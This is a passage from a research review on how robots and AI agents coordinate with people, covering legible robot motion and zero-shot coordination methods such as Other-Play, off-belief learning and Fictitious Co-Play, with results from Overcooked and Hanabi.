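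People's first guesses were much further from the right object with 20 objects than with five (p < 0.0001), under both legible planning methods tested. Some of this drop in accuracy would occur even if people guessed at random, since 20 objects leave more ways to be wrong. The two methods did about equally well with five objects, but with 20, a new method that pushes the arm away from nearby objects beat an established one. A test with few objects may therefore fail to show which method works better with many. The study did not include an ordinary efficient movement for comparison, so it is unclear whether either method helped with 20 objects.

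### Which part of the intent to show

Someone taking an object from a robot's hand already knows the robot's goal but needs to know how to grip the object. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Keenan and Dessing (2025) studied such handovers in virtual reality. Participants used a hand-held tool to take a peg from a robot arm, and had to match the peg's tilt to pick it up. The arm turned the peg to its final tilt either before moving forward, during the first half of the movement, throughout the movement, or only in the second half.

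When the peg turned late, people took longer to reach it than in any other condition. They also missed it more often than when it had turned beforehand or throughout. The arm held the peg out for only about half a second, so a slow start could make them miss it. The experiment was exploratory, and the analysis covers only 19 people, but the result makes sense because knowing where the arm was going was of little use to people who did not yet know which way to turn their hand.

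An agent can make its goal clear and still leave its partner unsure what to do. To be useful, it has to work out what the partner must decide next and show the part of its intent that affects that decision. For example, a pedestrian in a hallway hardly needs to know where a robot is going, but does need to know which side it will pass on.

In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested this idea with 45 people in a hallway two metres wide and nearly six metres long. The participants walked back and forth to put stickers on easels at either end, and a wheeled robot always came the other way. In each trial they crossed six times, and the robot followed one of five strategies.

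With no signalling, the robot drove to the other end and avoided collisions. With destination signalling, it tried to show which end it was heading for. A fixed-side robot steered early towards a side chosen at random for each encounter, whatever the person did. An adaptive-side robot estimated from the person's movement which side they were likely to take, and signalled the other. Under the last strategy, Social Momentum, the robot tracked how it and the person were moving around each other and reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging.

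| Strategy | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Conflict settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No signalling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

Participants rated the two strategies that adapted to them as significantly more competent than the other three. They rated destination signalling lowest, though not significantly lower than no signalling. Destination signalling was also more mentally and physically demanding than either adaptive strategy. People changed speed more abruptly around the robots that signalled a destination or gave no signal than around any robot that signalled a side.

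Destination signalling failed because, in a hallway, the efficient path to the far end already shows that the robot is going there. The most legible movement is therefore also the most predictable one, and it runs straight at the pedestrian. Participants complained that this robot "took the same path I was moving".

Participants also rated legibility directly, through the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". Their ratings did not differ significantly between strategies, perhaps partly because of the wording. A robot driving down a hallway is obviously heading for the other end, so people could agree with the statement without knowing on which side it would pass.

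Goyal and colleagues then used the recorded movements to calculate, at each moment, how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted a conflict as settled once this predicted distance stayed above 80 centimetres, measured from centre to centre. With all three strategies that signalled a side, conflicts ended about a second or more before the closest approach. With destination signalling, they lasted almost until the robot and the person were level.

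They read an early settlement as a sign that the person had understood the robot early. But the predicted gap also widens if the robot moves aside and the person notices nothing. The last column of the table shows that the robots that settled conflicts sooner also did more of the avoiding. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having more room, and the experiment cannot show how much. Comparing the side-signalling robots with a robot that makes just as much room, but too late to serve as a signal, could separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the extra room.

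The study shows that the benefit did not come just from following local custom. People and robots passed on the same side in 69% of encounters, so there was a convention. Encounters with the destination-signalling robot followed that convention 81% of the time, and those with the fixed-side robot only about half the time. Yet the fixed-side robot settled conflicts earlier and made people's walking smoother.

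The fixed-side robot could not predict what the person would do, and some participants said it did not adapt to how they walked. The adaptive-side robot gave the same kind of signal but first predicted what the person was likely to do, and participants rated it higher for competence and lower for discomfort. This fits the 2004 demand that each partner should be able to predict the other. The movement data are less clear, since people walked about as smoothly beside either robot.

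### People who are not paying attention

Most tests of legible motion use observers whose only task is to watch. In their second study, Goyal and colleagues had 45 new participants walk the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive-side strategy or no signalling. The listening task distracted participants, who reported about twice as much mental demand as the people in the first study and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11.

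A statistical test found no sign that distraction changed the effect of any strategy. The researchers had expected legible motion to help distracted people more, because these people would leave more of the coordination to the robot. It could also have helped them less, if they failed to notice the signal. With distracted walkers, conflicts were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 with no signalling, the same order as for attentive walkers. People also walked more smoothly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the one that gave no signal.

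However, the distracted walkers no longer rated the robots differently. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may respond to a robot's movement at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what it intends. The robot may also simply have got out of the way of people who barely noticed it. Either way, a designer who relied on questionnaires would have missed the difference. The robot moved at only a third of a metre per second, which gave people plenty of time to react, so a faster one might produce different results.

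When a signal is useful depends on the robot's surroundings as well as on people's attention. An early signal is worthwhile only if the robot is somewhere it can make its goal clear. The standard legibility formula gives the most weight to the start of a movement. Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, tested this weighting with 32 people and a robot that drove between six goals. On some routes, the robot first had to cross an area where it could hardly show which goal it was heading for. On those routes, observers were confident of the goal for longer if the robot signaled later, whether or not they had a distracting task.

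### People who supervise a robot

A supervisor needs to know whether the robot is about to make a mistake. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people watch a robot arm try to put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. Participants could take hold of the arm and redirect it whenever they thought they should. They believed it was learning from them, but it followed a fixed script. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for half of the participants and in 25% for the others. Its movements were legible, predictable, or deliberately misleading about where it was going.

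People failed to correct 11% of the incompetent arm's mistakes but only 3% of the competent arm's, and they needlessly corrected 10% of the competent arm's successful movements but only 2% of the incompetent arm's. The researchers had expected the opposite, thinking people would trust the competent arm and let some of its mistakes through, and would interfere with the incompetent arm when it was doing fine. When the movements were legible or predictable, people also stepped in earlier with the competent arm.

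Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue could also explain the missed corrections, because the incompetent arm needed correcting three times as often. But participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against fatigue.

Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of when to step in. With only ten participants in each combination of competence and movement, the study could have missed a modest effect. Legible motion was also unlikely to help much in this task. When movements were legible or predictable, people waited on average until the arm had covered 84 to 96% of its path, by which time any movement has largely revealed its target. And in half of the planned failures, the arm was going to miss the holes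 and put the shape down near the right one. A legible movement can show which hole the arm is aiming for, but it is not designed to warn that the arm will miss.

The same problem arises when a person and a robot steer an arm together, because the user has to judge whether the robot has correctly inferred what they want. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore built an arm for people with motor impairments whose movements show which object it has inferred the user wants.

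## Why agents trained with copies of themselves confuse people

Legible robots plan their movements using a model of what a person will infer from those movements, but agents that learn by self-play have no such model. Each agent learns to work with a copy of itself that changes whenever it does, so the two stay coordinated however odd their habits become.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots on a collision course. Each can swerve left, swerve right or slow down, and they pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. Suppose, using invented figures, that the untrained robots swerve right in 51% of encounters and left in 49%. Swerving right then works slightly more often, so training makes it more likely, which makes it work more often still, until both robots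 always swerve right. Another training run might start with the percentages reversed and end with two robots that always swerve left. Both pairs have perfect scores, but a robot from one run will crash into a robot from the other. If the two outcomes are equally common, robots from separate runs crash in half of their meetings.

Both runs achieved the goal of self-play, which is to find the joint policy (one policy for each player) with the highest expected score, J(π¹, π²). Here two joint policies share the highest score, and chance determines which one a run finds. Slowing down might be safe with either kind of robot, but it takes longer, and two copies that already pass each other at full speed gain nothing from it.

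Conventions can become much stranger when the players also exchange information. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the newest card was playable. Hu and colleagues examined a pair of agents from different training runs in which one used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second card".

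### Why self-play is safer in competitive games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A minimax policy has the best possible worst-case result across all opponents. If that result is a draw, no opponent can beat the policy, even by playing unusually. Treutlein and colleagues point out that all optimal policies in such games are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent, so an agent's arbitrary habits don't hurt its results.

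Carroll and colleagues compare two small games in which the AI moves first and the human second. In the competitive game, the AI goes right because it gets at least 3 points there however the human replies. The human makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI goes left, expecting the human to choose the branch that gives them both 8. The human chooses the other branch, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

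In a cooperative game, a policy designed for the worst-case partner often guarantees nothing useful. In the Overcooked kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, a partner who stands still keeps the score at zero whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has to rely on some expectation of how its partner will behave, and self-play teaches it to expect a partner that behaves like itself.

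### Self-play agents in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested how badly that expectation fails with people. Three of their five kitchens are the crowded one (Cramped Room), the one that gives each cook a different advantage (Asymmetric Advantages) and the one divided by a counter (Forced Coordination). In the fourth, Coordination Ring, both cooks have to travel around a loop without blocking each other. In the fifth, Counter Circuit, the best plan, which is not obvious, is to pass onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

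The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split them in half, and trained a model on each half to choose the action a person would choose in a given situation. One model served as a training partner for a new agent. The other, the human proxy, stood in for people in the tests. Because the two models were separate, no agent had practised with the partner it would face, except one that the researchers deliberately trained with the proxy to see how high a score was possible. In three kitchens most of these models did about as well as an average person, but in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they did clearly worse.

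The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies. They scored far lower with the human proxy, and struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better with the proxy. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because the agent trained with the proxy itself faced the same mistakes and still scored far higher than the self-play agents.

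Carroll and colleagues also tested the agents with 60 people recruited online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent, for 400 time steps per kitchen. In three kitchens, the agent that had practised with a human model scored higher than the agents that had not, and in the other two it scored about as high as the best of them. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01), but its advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy.

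Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people, unlike the proxy, can adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving area even when its partner was in the way, and people learned to keep clear. In Coordination Ring, it acted as if everyone would go round in one direction at any given stage of the task, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used only the top pot, and waited for the person to serve soup from it while they were filling the bottom one. These observations are informal, but they suggest that the people did most of the predicting. The researchers also checked how well each agent's policy forecast the actions of its human partners. The self-play policies did so poorly, although self-play had in effect taught the agents to expect partners who act as they do.

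### Private conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, write the cross-play score of two joint policies A and B as

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²)]

A¹ is the policy that A gives to player 1, and B² is the policy that B gives to player 2. A and B each play both seats once, and the score is the average. If agents score much higher in self-play than in cross-play, they depend on something that only their own training partner shares. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easy proxy for coordination with people. If agents from two runs of the same method cannot cooperate, they are unlikely to do better with anyone else. In their Hanabi experiments, agents trained with a strong self-play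 method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own partners and 2.52 in cross-play.

Clashing conventions may not explain every such drop. Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that practising with a human model shows an agent a wider range of situations. They thought it unlikely but could not rule it out. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in the same five kitchens. They let agents from separate runs play together and saved every tenth situation that arose. Each agent then continued training with its own copy, but started each game from one of the saved situations. No agent trained with one from another run, so agents from different runs could not develop shared conventions.

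| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own copy | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, there was no gap between agents' scores with their own copies and with strangers, and in Forced Coordination the varied starts almost removed the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from unfamiliar situations, and that the original Overcooked is a poor test of coordination with strangers. That conclusion is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, where cross-play scores doubled but agents still scored 71 points lower with strangers than with their own copies. Some of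 the remaining gap may come from agents adopting different conventions, since they can go round the ring clockwise or anticlockwise.

The result qualifies Carroll and colleagues' study but does not overturn it. A self-play agent may fail because its partner follows another convention, or because the partner has put a plate somewhere the agent has never seen one. When Gessler and colleagues tried the original study's agents and left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. *PopGen* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a self-play agent that had specialised in serving soup met a partner that filled pots but never started them cooking. The agent fetched a dish about 22 times per game but never started a pot or served anything. With a partner that already did the serving, it did almost nothing. A person watching could easily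 mistake either failure for a plan they didn't understand.

Clashing conventions matter more when one partner knows something the other does not, so Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens where, for example, only one cook can see which recipe is wanted. Self-play agents developed private codes to share this information, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one of these kitchens, the agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 in cross-play, where some pairs kept delivering the wrong dish. Training from varied starts raised the cross-play score only to −17.

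### Other-Play and the odd lever

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, prevents an agent from relying on choices that a stranger could just as well have made differently. They explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they get its reward. Otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

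In one game, two players each pull a lever and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each, and the odd one is worth 0.9. An agent trained with copies of itself settles on one of the nine and scores 1 with its own copy. But agents from separate training runs settle on different levers, so two of them match only once in nine meetings on average, for an average score of about 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the odd lever, but agents trained this way never choose it because it is worth slightly less than the others.

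Other-Play gets there by changing what training maximises. A symmetry, φ, is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but the odd lever has to stay where it is because no other lever pays 0.9. The two objectives are:

Self-play: maximise J(π¹, π²)

Other-Play: maximise E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))]

E_φ is the average over all the symmetries, each equally likely. If the agent's policy is to pull lever 3, the shuffle is equally likely to send the partner's choice to any of the nine equal levers, so the average reward is 1/9 × 1, or about 0.11. If the policy is to pull the odd lever, no shuffle changes the partner's choice, and the average is 0.9. Other-Play would still choose the odd lever if its reward were 0.2, since that is more than 1/9.

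The rules of Hanabi treat all five colours alike, so Other-Play randomly shuffles the colours separately for each player during training. One player's red may be the other's blue, so a code such as "red means play your newest card" stops working. Other-Play raised the self-play method's average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. A version that also learned to predict which of its cards were playable improved from 17.65 to 22.07.

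Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Teams averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include the cards played by teams that lost all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. For each shuffle of the deck, one person played with the Other-Play agent and a different person played with the self-play agent. The Other-Play team won 15 of these 20 comparisons and tied two (p = 0.004).

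In the same experiment, the self-play agent averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents whose training differed from its own only in the random starting point, but people scored less than half that with it. A high cross-play score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with people, though a low one is good evidence that it will struggle.

Cross-play also has a narrower weakness. It usually pairs several runs of one program, whereas independent firms would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details and kept the 11 that could play competently with their own copies. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so using a single program seems harmless here. The researchers tested only one game, Yokai, and one underlying learning method.

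Shuffling the colours also leaves some private conventions intact. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". This code works under any shuffle because it doesn't depend on the colour, but a stranger has no way to guess it.

Treutlein and colleagues traced the problem to the theory behind Other-Play. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play was the best possible method for designers who can agree on a learning method but have no shared labels for the actions. Their proof assumed that one solution would score highest. Treutlein and colleagues showed that several incompatible solutions can tie, so that separate runs again choose between them by chance. They suspect that such ties help explain why the simplest version of Other-Play still lost about 8 points in Hanabi cross-play. A shared rule for breaking ties repairs the proof, but the rule is itself an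 arbitrary agreement made in advance, and zero-shot coordination is meant to work without such agreements. They concluded that researchers had formalized the wrong problem, and suggested letting designers agree only on high-level ideas, without sharing code or random starting points.

The designer also has to know the symmetries beforehand, and in Overcooked they vary from kitchen to kitchen. In the kitchen where ordinary self-play fell from 154 to −55, Gessler and colleagues' version of Other-Play shuffled the recipe ingredients. Agents trained this way scored 122 with their own copies and 4 in cross-play. Private codes mostly stopped earning them points, but they had not found a public code to use instead.

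### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, a later method that Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), limits what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. The agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed, known policy, π₀, had produced it. It then plans as if both players will use the new policy, π₁, from now on. In the usual starting case, π₀ chooses actions at random.

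Suppose a Hanabi player learns that one of their cards is green. If the partner gives colour hints only for playable cards, the hint also means "play it". But a random partner would have been just as likely to give the hint if the card had been useless. The agent therefore learns only that the card is green, which the rules guarantee. The researchers call such information grounded. In symbols, the value of a situation to player i is

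V(τⁱ) = E [V_π₁(τ)], with τ drawn from P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

τⁱ is the history as player i has seen it, and τ is a complete history, including hidden facts such as the player's own cards. The probability uses π₀ to work out what the hidden facts might be, and V_π₁ is the score that π₁ would go on to earn if they were true.

A small guessing game illustrates the consequences. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. A correct guess from Bob earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. He can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

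Self-play agents use the free light as a code. "On" means cat in some runs and dog in others, so in cross-play they score +10 in about half the pairings and −10 in the rest. An off-belief Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it on at random, so he learns nothing from it. Guessing would then earn him 0 on average, so he takes the half point. Alice's best option is to remove the barrier, which earns 10 − 5 = 5. Every run reaches this solution, so an Alice from one run can play it with a Bob from any other.

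The method can be repeated. A level 1 agent interprets past actions as if they were random. A level 2 agent interprets them as if a level 1 agent had chosen them, so it expects its partner to share useful facts and avoid harmful moves. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level 2 agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. A level 3 agent interprets actions as those of a level 2 agent, and a level 4 agent interprets them as those of a level 3 agent. The agents develop conventions at successive levels, but each level builds on the one below, so in theory every training run arrives at the same conventions.

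Hu and colleagues tested the levels in two-player Hanabi. For a human proxy they used an agent that imitated games from an online platform.

| Agent | With own partner | Cross-play | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
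| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used a different neural network, so their row is only roughly comparable. Level 1 scores almost 21 points with practically no conventions, and scores nearly as well with a partner from another run. Higher levels recover nearly all the points that self-play gains from its private codes. Other-Play, by contrast, falls from 21.77 in cross-play to 8.55 with the proxy, which also suggests that cross-play can make a method look better than it is.

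Off-belief learning is guaranteed to give a single solution only when players take turns. If both move at once and the game then ends, neither has a past action to interpret, and off-belief learning reduces to self-play. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the lever game, or two people in a corridor who each step to one side at the same moment. A designer can work around this by pretending that one player moves first, but the solution may depend on which player that is, so the designers would have to agree on the order.

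### What people find natural

Other-Play and off-belief learning both replace arbitrary choices with ones that follow from the structure of the game. They will help people only if people see the same structure and act on it. Whether people choose the odd lever is a direct test of this, and economists had already given people almost the same game.

*Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) describes two earlier experiments with games in which, for example, four options paid each player 10 and a fifth paid 9, again only if both players chose the same one. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, while people in Nottingham spread their choices almost evenly over all five options. One suggested explanation is that other games in the Amsterdam experiment, where the best clue was an odd one out, may have primed participants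 to look for one. The paper's own experiment, with three options, supports the idea that people find the best joint choice harder to recognise when every alternative would pay both players more. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever may therefore be making the only defensible choice and still fail to coordinate with a human partner who never considered it.

People also coordinate through labels, which Other-Play is designed to ignore. Two people who have lost each other in New York can think of a famous meeting place, and walkers in Bordeaux can keep right. Left and right are mirror images, and if a designer gives Other-Play that symmetry, a robot trained with it cannot learn to keep right, even though the custom would make it predictable to the people around it.

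The evidence on grounded play is more favourable, but it shows a similar limit. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculated how often the cards Hanabi players put down would be expected to fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then subtracted how often those cards actually failed. The difference measures how much conventions helped the players. It was 1.6 percentage points for level 1, 21.7 for level 5 (one level above those in the table) and 26.2 for people.

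In common situations, people and the higher-level agents behaved much alike. If colour hints had carried only their literal meaning, 41% of the cards that level 5 agents played straight after one would have failed, but fewer than 1% did. The agents had learned that a colour hint marks a card as playable, and people used much the same rule.

People and Level 5 differed on hints that point to a different card from the one they touch, as in a finesse. When people responded to a colour hint by immediately playing another card they had no hint about, the literal failure rate was 70% and the actual rate was 6%. Level 5 hardly ever made such a play. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the method may be unable to express these hints, because it interprets each one as coming from a fixed policy that never used hints that way. Adding more levels would not necessarily help.

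The human games show that people can become very predictable to one another through conventions that nobody could derive from the rules. An agent that joins such a group has to learn the conventions from its members. The games don't show what a beginner would find natural, because they came from a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players.

Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that, unlike off-belief agents, human players choose their discards partly so that others can predict them, and that they adapt to each other and invent new conventions during a game. A policy fixed by training can adapt only in ways it has already learned. This is one reason to train an agent with varied partners, as *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) does with self-play agents that follow different conventions.

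## How an AI learns to anticipate and adapt to people

An agent that trains only with a copy of itself never has to learn what kind of partner it has. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) addressed this with Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many different partners and needs no recordings of people.

### Practising with many partners

The researchers first train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents can settle on different private conventions. They save three versions of each agent, taken before training, when it earns half of its final score, and at the end of training. This gives them a pool of 96 partners that range from novices to experts.

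A new agent then plays with partners drawn at random from the pool, and learns to earn the highest average score across all of them:

maximise E_partner [J(agent, partner)]

The partners no longer learn at this stage. They can't adapt to the new agent's odd habits, as a copy in self-play would, so the agent has to do all the adjusting.

Fictitious Co-Play agents needed practice with novices to perform well. Paired with a human proxy, they served an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents that had practised only with fully trained partners. Paired with untrained partners, they served 8.6, compared with 1.0. Experts from different runs may go round the kitchen in different directions, but they rarely stand still, whereas people do so for much of the game. The novices may have taught the agents to adapt to their partners. They may also just have exposed the agents to more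 of the unfamiliar situations that Gessler and colleagues blamed for many self-play failures, and the scores cannot separate these two benefits.

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a changing series of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soup than teams with a self-play agent or with an agent that had practised with a model of human play (p < 0.001 for each). People preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every alternative. It used the two pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got "stuck" until the person moved.

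Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a pool of partners that vary in conventions and skill but share the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so the partners in the pool all learn to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still fetch only tomatoes. Because the Fictitious Co-Play agent never trained with such a partner, it spoils the person's soup.

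Random starting points are also an unreliable source of variety, because several runs may arrive at the same convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that deliberately searches for new conventions. It trains agents one after another and rewards each for playing well with a copy of itself but badly with the earlier agents. Two agents that take different routes but divide the work in the same way can still cook together, so CoMeDi does not treat them as different.

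An agent rewarded for failing with other agents may learn to sabotage games. It can open with a pointless move, such as leaving a plate in an odd place, and stop cooperating if its partner does not respond as a copy of itself would. To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some practice games with a random mixture of moves from the new agent and an earlier one, then switches without notice to ordinary self-play. As a result, the agent can no longer infer from an unfamiliar position that sabotage will be rewarded.

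Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent on eight conventions found in this way and tested it with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, where both cooks must move round a loop, it averaged 3.68, against 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The researchers estimated that 20 of the 25 players mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play had found, three followed a second and two a third. Nobody kept to one convention throughout, so an agent trained only on the most popular one would sometimes have failed to predict even the people who favoured it.

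*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed pool of partners with a model that generates new ones. The method, GAMMA, compresses each recorded game into a list of numbers, z, that represents the player's style, and it learns to predict the player's next action from z and the game so far. A new z produces a new partner, for example one whose style lies between two recorded ones. A few human games are enough to steer the choice of z towards human-like partners. The recordings can come from agents or people, and GAMMA improved scores with real people in both cases. Contrary to Strouse and colleagues' result, Liang and colleagues found that human recordings worked better for training, especially in a more complex kitchen.

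Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied practice partners by taking points from a partner whenever it comes close to a chosen situation, so it has to find another way to do the job. The new agent practises with these partners and with a copy of itself, without knowing what the partners are avoiding.

The benefit is clearest in a task where four agents start in the middle of a grid and have to occupy four different goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 in cross-play. The cross-play score was 236 with Fictitious Co-Play and 957 with state blocking. Even in a very simple task, a pool of random runs can evidently miss most of the conventions an agent will meet.

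### Practising in many kitchens

Most of these agents practise in the same kitchen where researchers later test them, but a household robot would have to cope with a new person and a new kitchen at once. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* builds on work by Kunal Jha and colleagues, who trained an agent only with a copy of itself but varied the kitchens. Their agent also cooperated better with unfamiliar people, perhaps because a convention that depends on one layout doesn't work in the next. When they tried to vary the partners as well, standard models did not perform well.

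Cross-Environment Co-Play, the method in the newer paper, combines the two kinds of variety:

| Practice partner | One kitchen | Many kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own copy | Self-play | Cross-environment training |
| A pool of frozen agents | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-Environment Co-Play |

Its first stage trains several agents separately by self-play in computer-generated kitchens, which vary in layout and in the positions of the onions, pots and serving points. As in Fictitious Co-Play, the researchers save an early, a middle and a late version of each agent. Three versions each of six agents make up the pool of 18 partners. The agents still have conflicting habits despite training in many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some tend to carry an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise.

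In the second stage, a new agent practises with the frozen partners across the generated kitchens. Its aim is

J = E_m,partner [S(agent, partner; m)]

where m is the kitchen and S is the score that the pair earns in it.

The researchers also give the agent a second job, which is to predict what the kitchen will look like one time step later. A network summarises everything the agent has seen so far in a list of numbers, z. One part of the agent uses z to choose an action, and another uses z and that action to predict the next state. The prediction loss is

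L = E [−log P(next state | z, agent's action)]

and the agent learns to maximise J − λL, where λ sets the weight of prediction relative to the score.

The loss does not refer explicitly to the partner, but the agent can only make it small by predicting what the partner will do. In an invented example, suppose an agent knows exactly how the kitchen works and what it is about to do itself, but has no idea whether its partner will move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It gives each possibility a probability of 0.2, so its loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If it learns to give the partner's actual move a probability of 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22. The agent chooses its actions using the same z, so it can also use whatever z contains about the partner.

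The researchers first tested the method on a foraging task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. With new goal positions and an unfamiliar partner, the agent trained only across environments earned about half as much as the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent, so varied surroundings alone had not prevented private conventions. In Overcooked, the new method had the highest average cross-play score over the five standard kitchens, although most of the competing methods had trained in those kitchens and it had not.

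In the test with people, 73 participants each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in random order. Teams with the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any of the others, which included agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and cross-environment training. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way.

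The agent predicted these people's movements better than chance, even though it had practised only with other agents. Its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores. The researchers suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, although accurate predictions could also have helped the team score. If skill is the explanation, the agent is worst at anticipating beginners, who probably need the most help.

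z seems to capture mostly the partner's general level of skill, not the details of what the partner intends to do next. The researchers could use z to tell whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and this became more reliable as the game went on. With people, the same estimate loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported.

The agent adapts its actions to the partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion next to a pot that contains one, while a farther pot contains two and needs only one more. With an expert partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot and leave the partner to bring the last onion. With a novice, it tends to fill the farther pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

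### Does predicting the partner help?

The test with 73 people compared complete methods, so it does not show how much the prediction task contributed. Without that task, the agent's cross-play scores fell, but the people in the test did not play with that version.

Kang and colleagues' agent also predicts its partner's next action and uses the prediction when choosing its own. In Counter Circuit, removing this step lowered the average cross-play score from 168 to 142, a modest drop given how much the scores varied between runs. Removing the partners with blocked situations lowered it to 38, so in that kitchen, at least, the variety of partners mattered far more than the explicit prediction.

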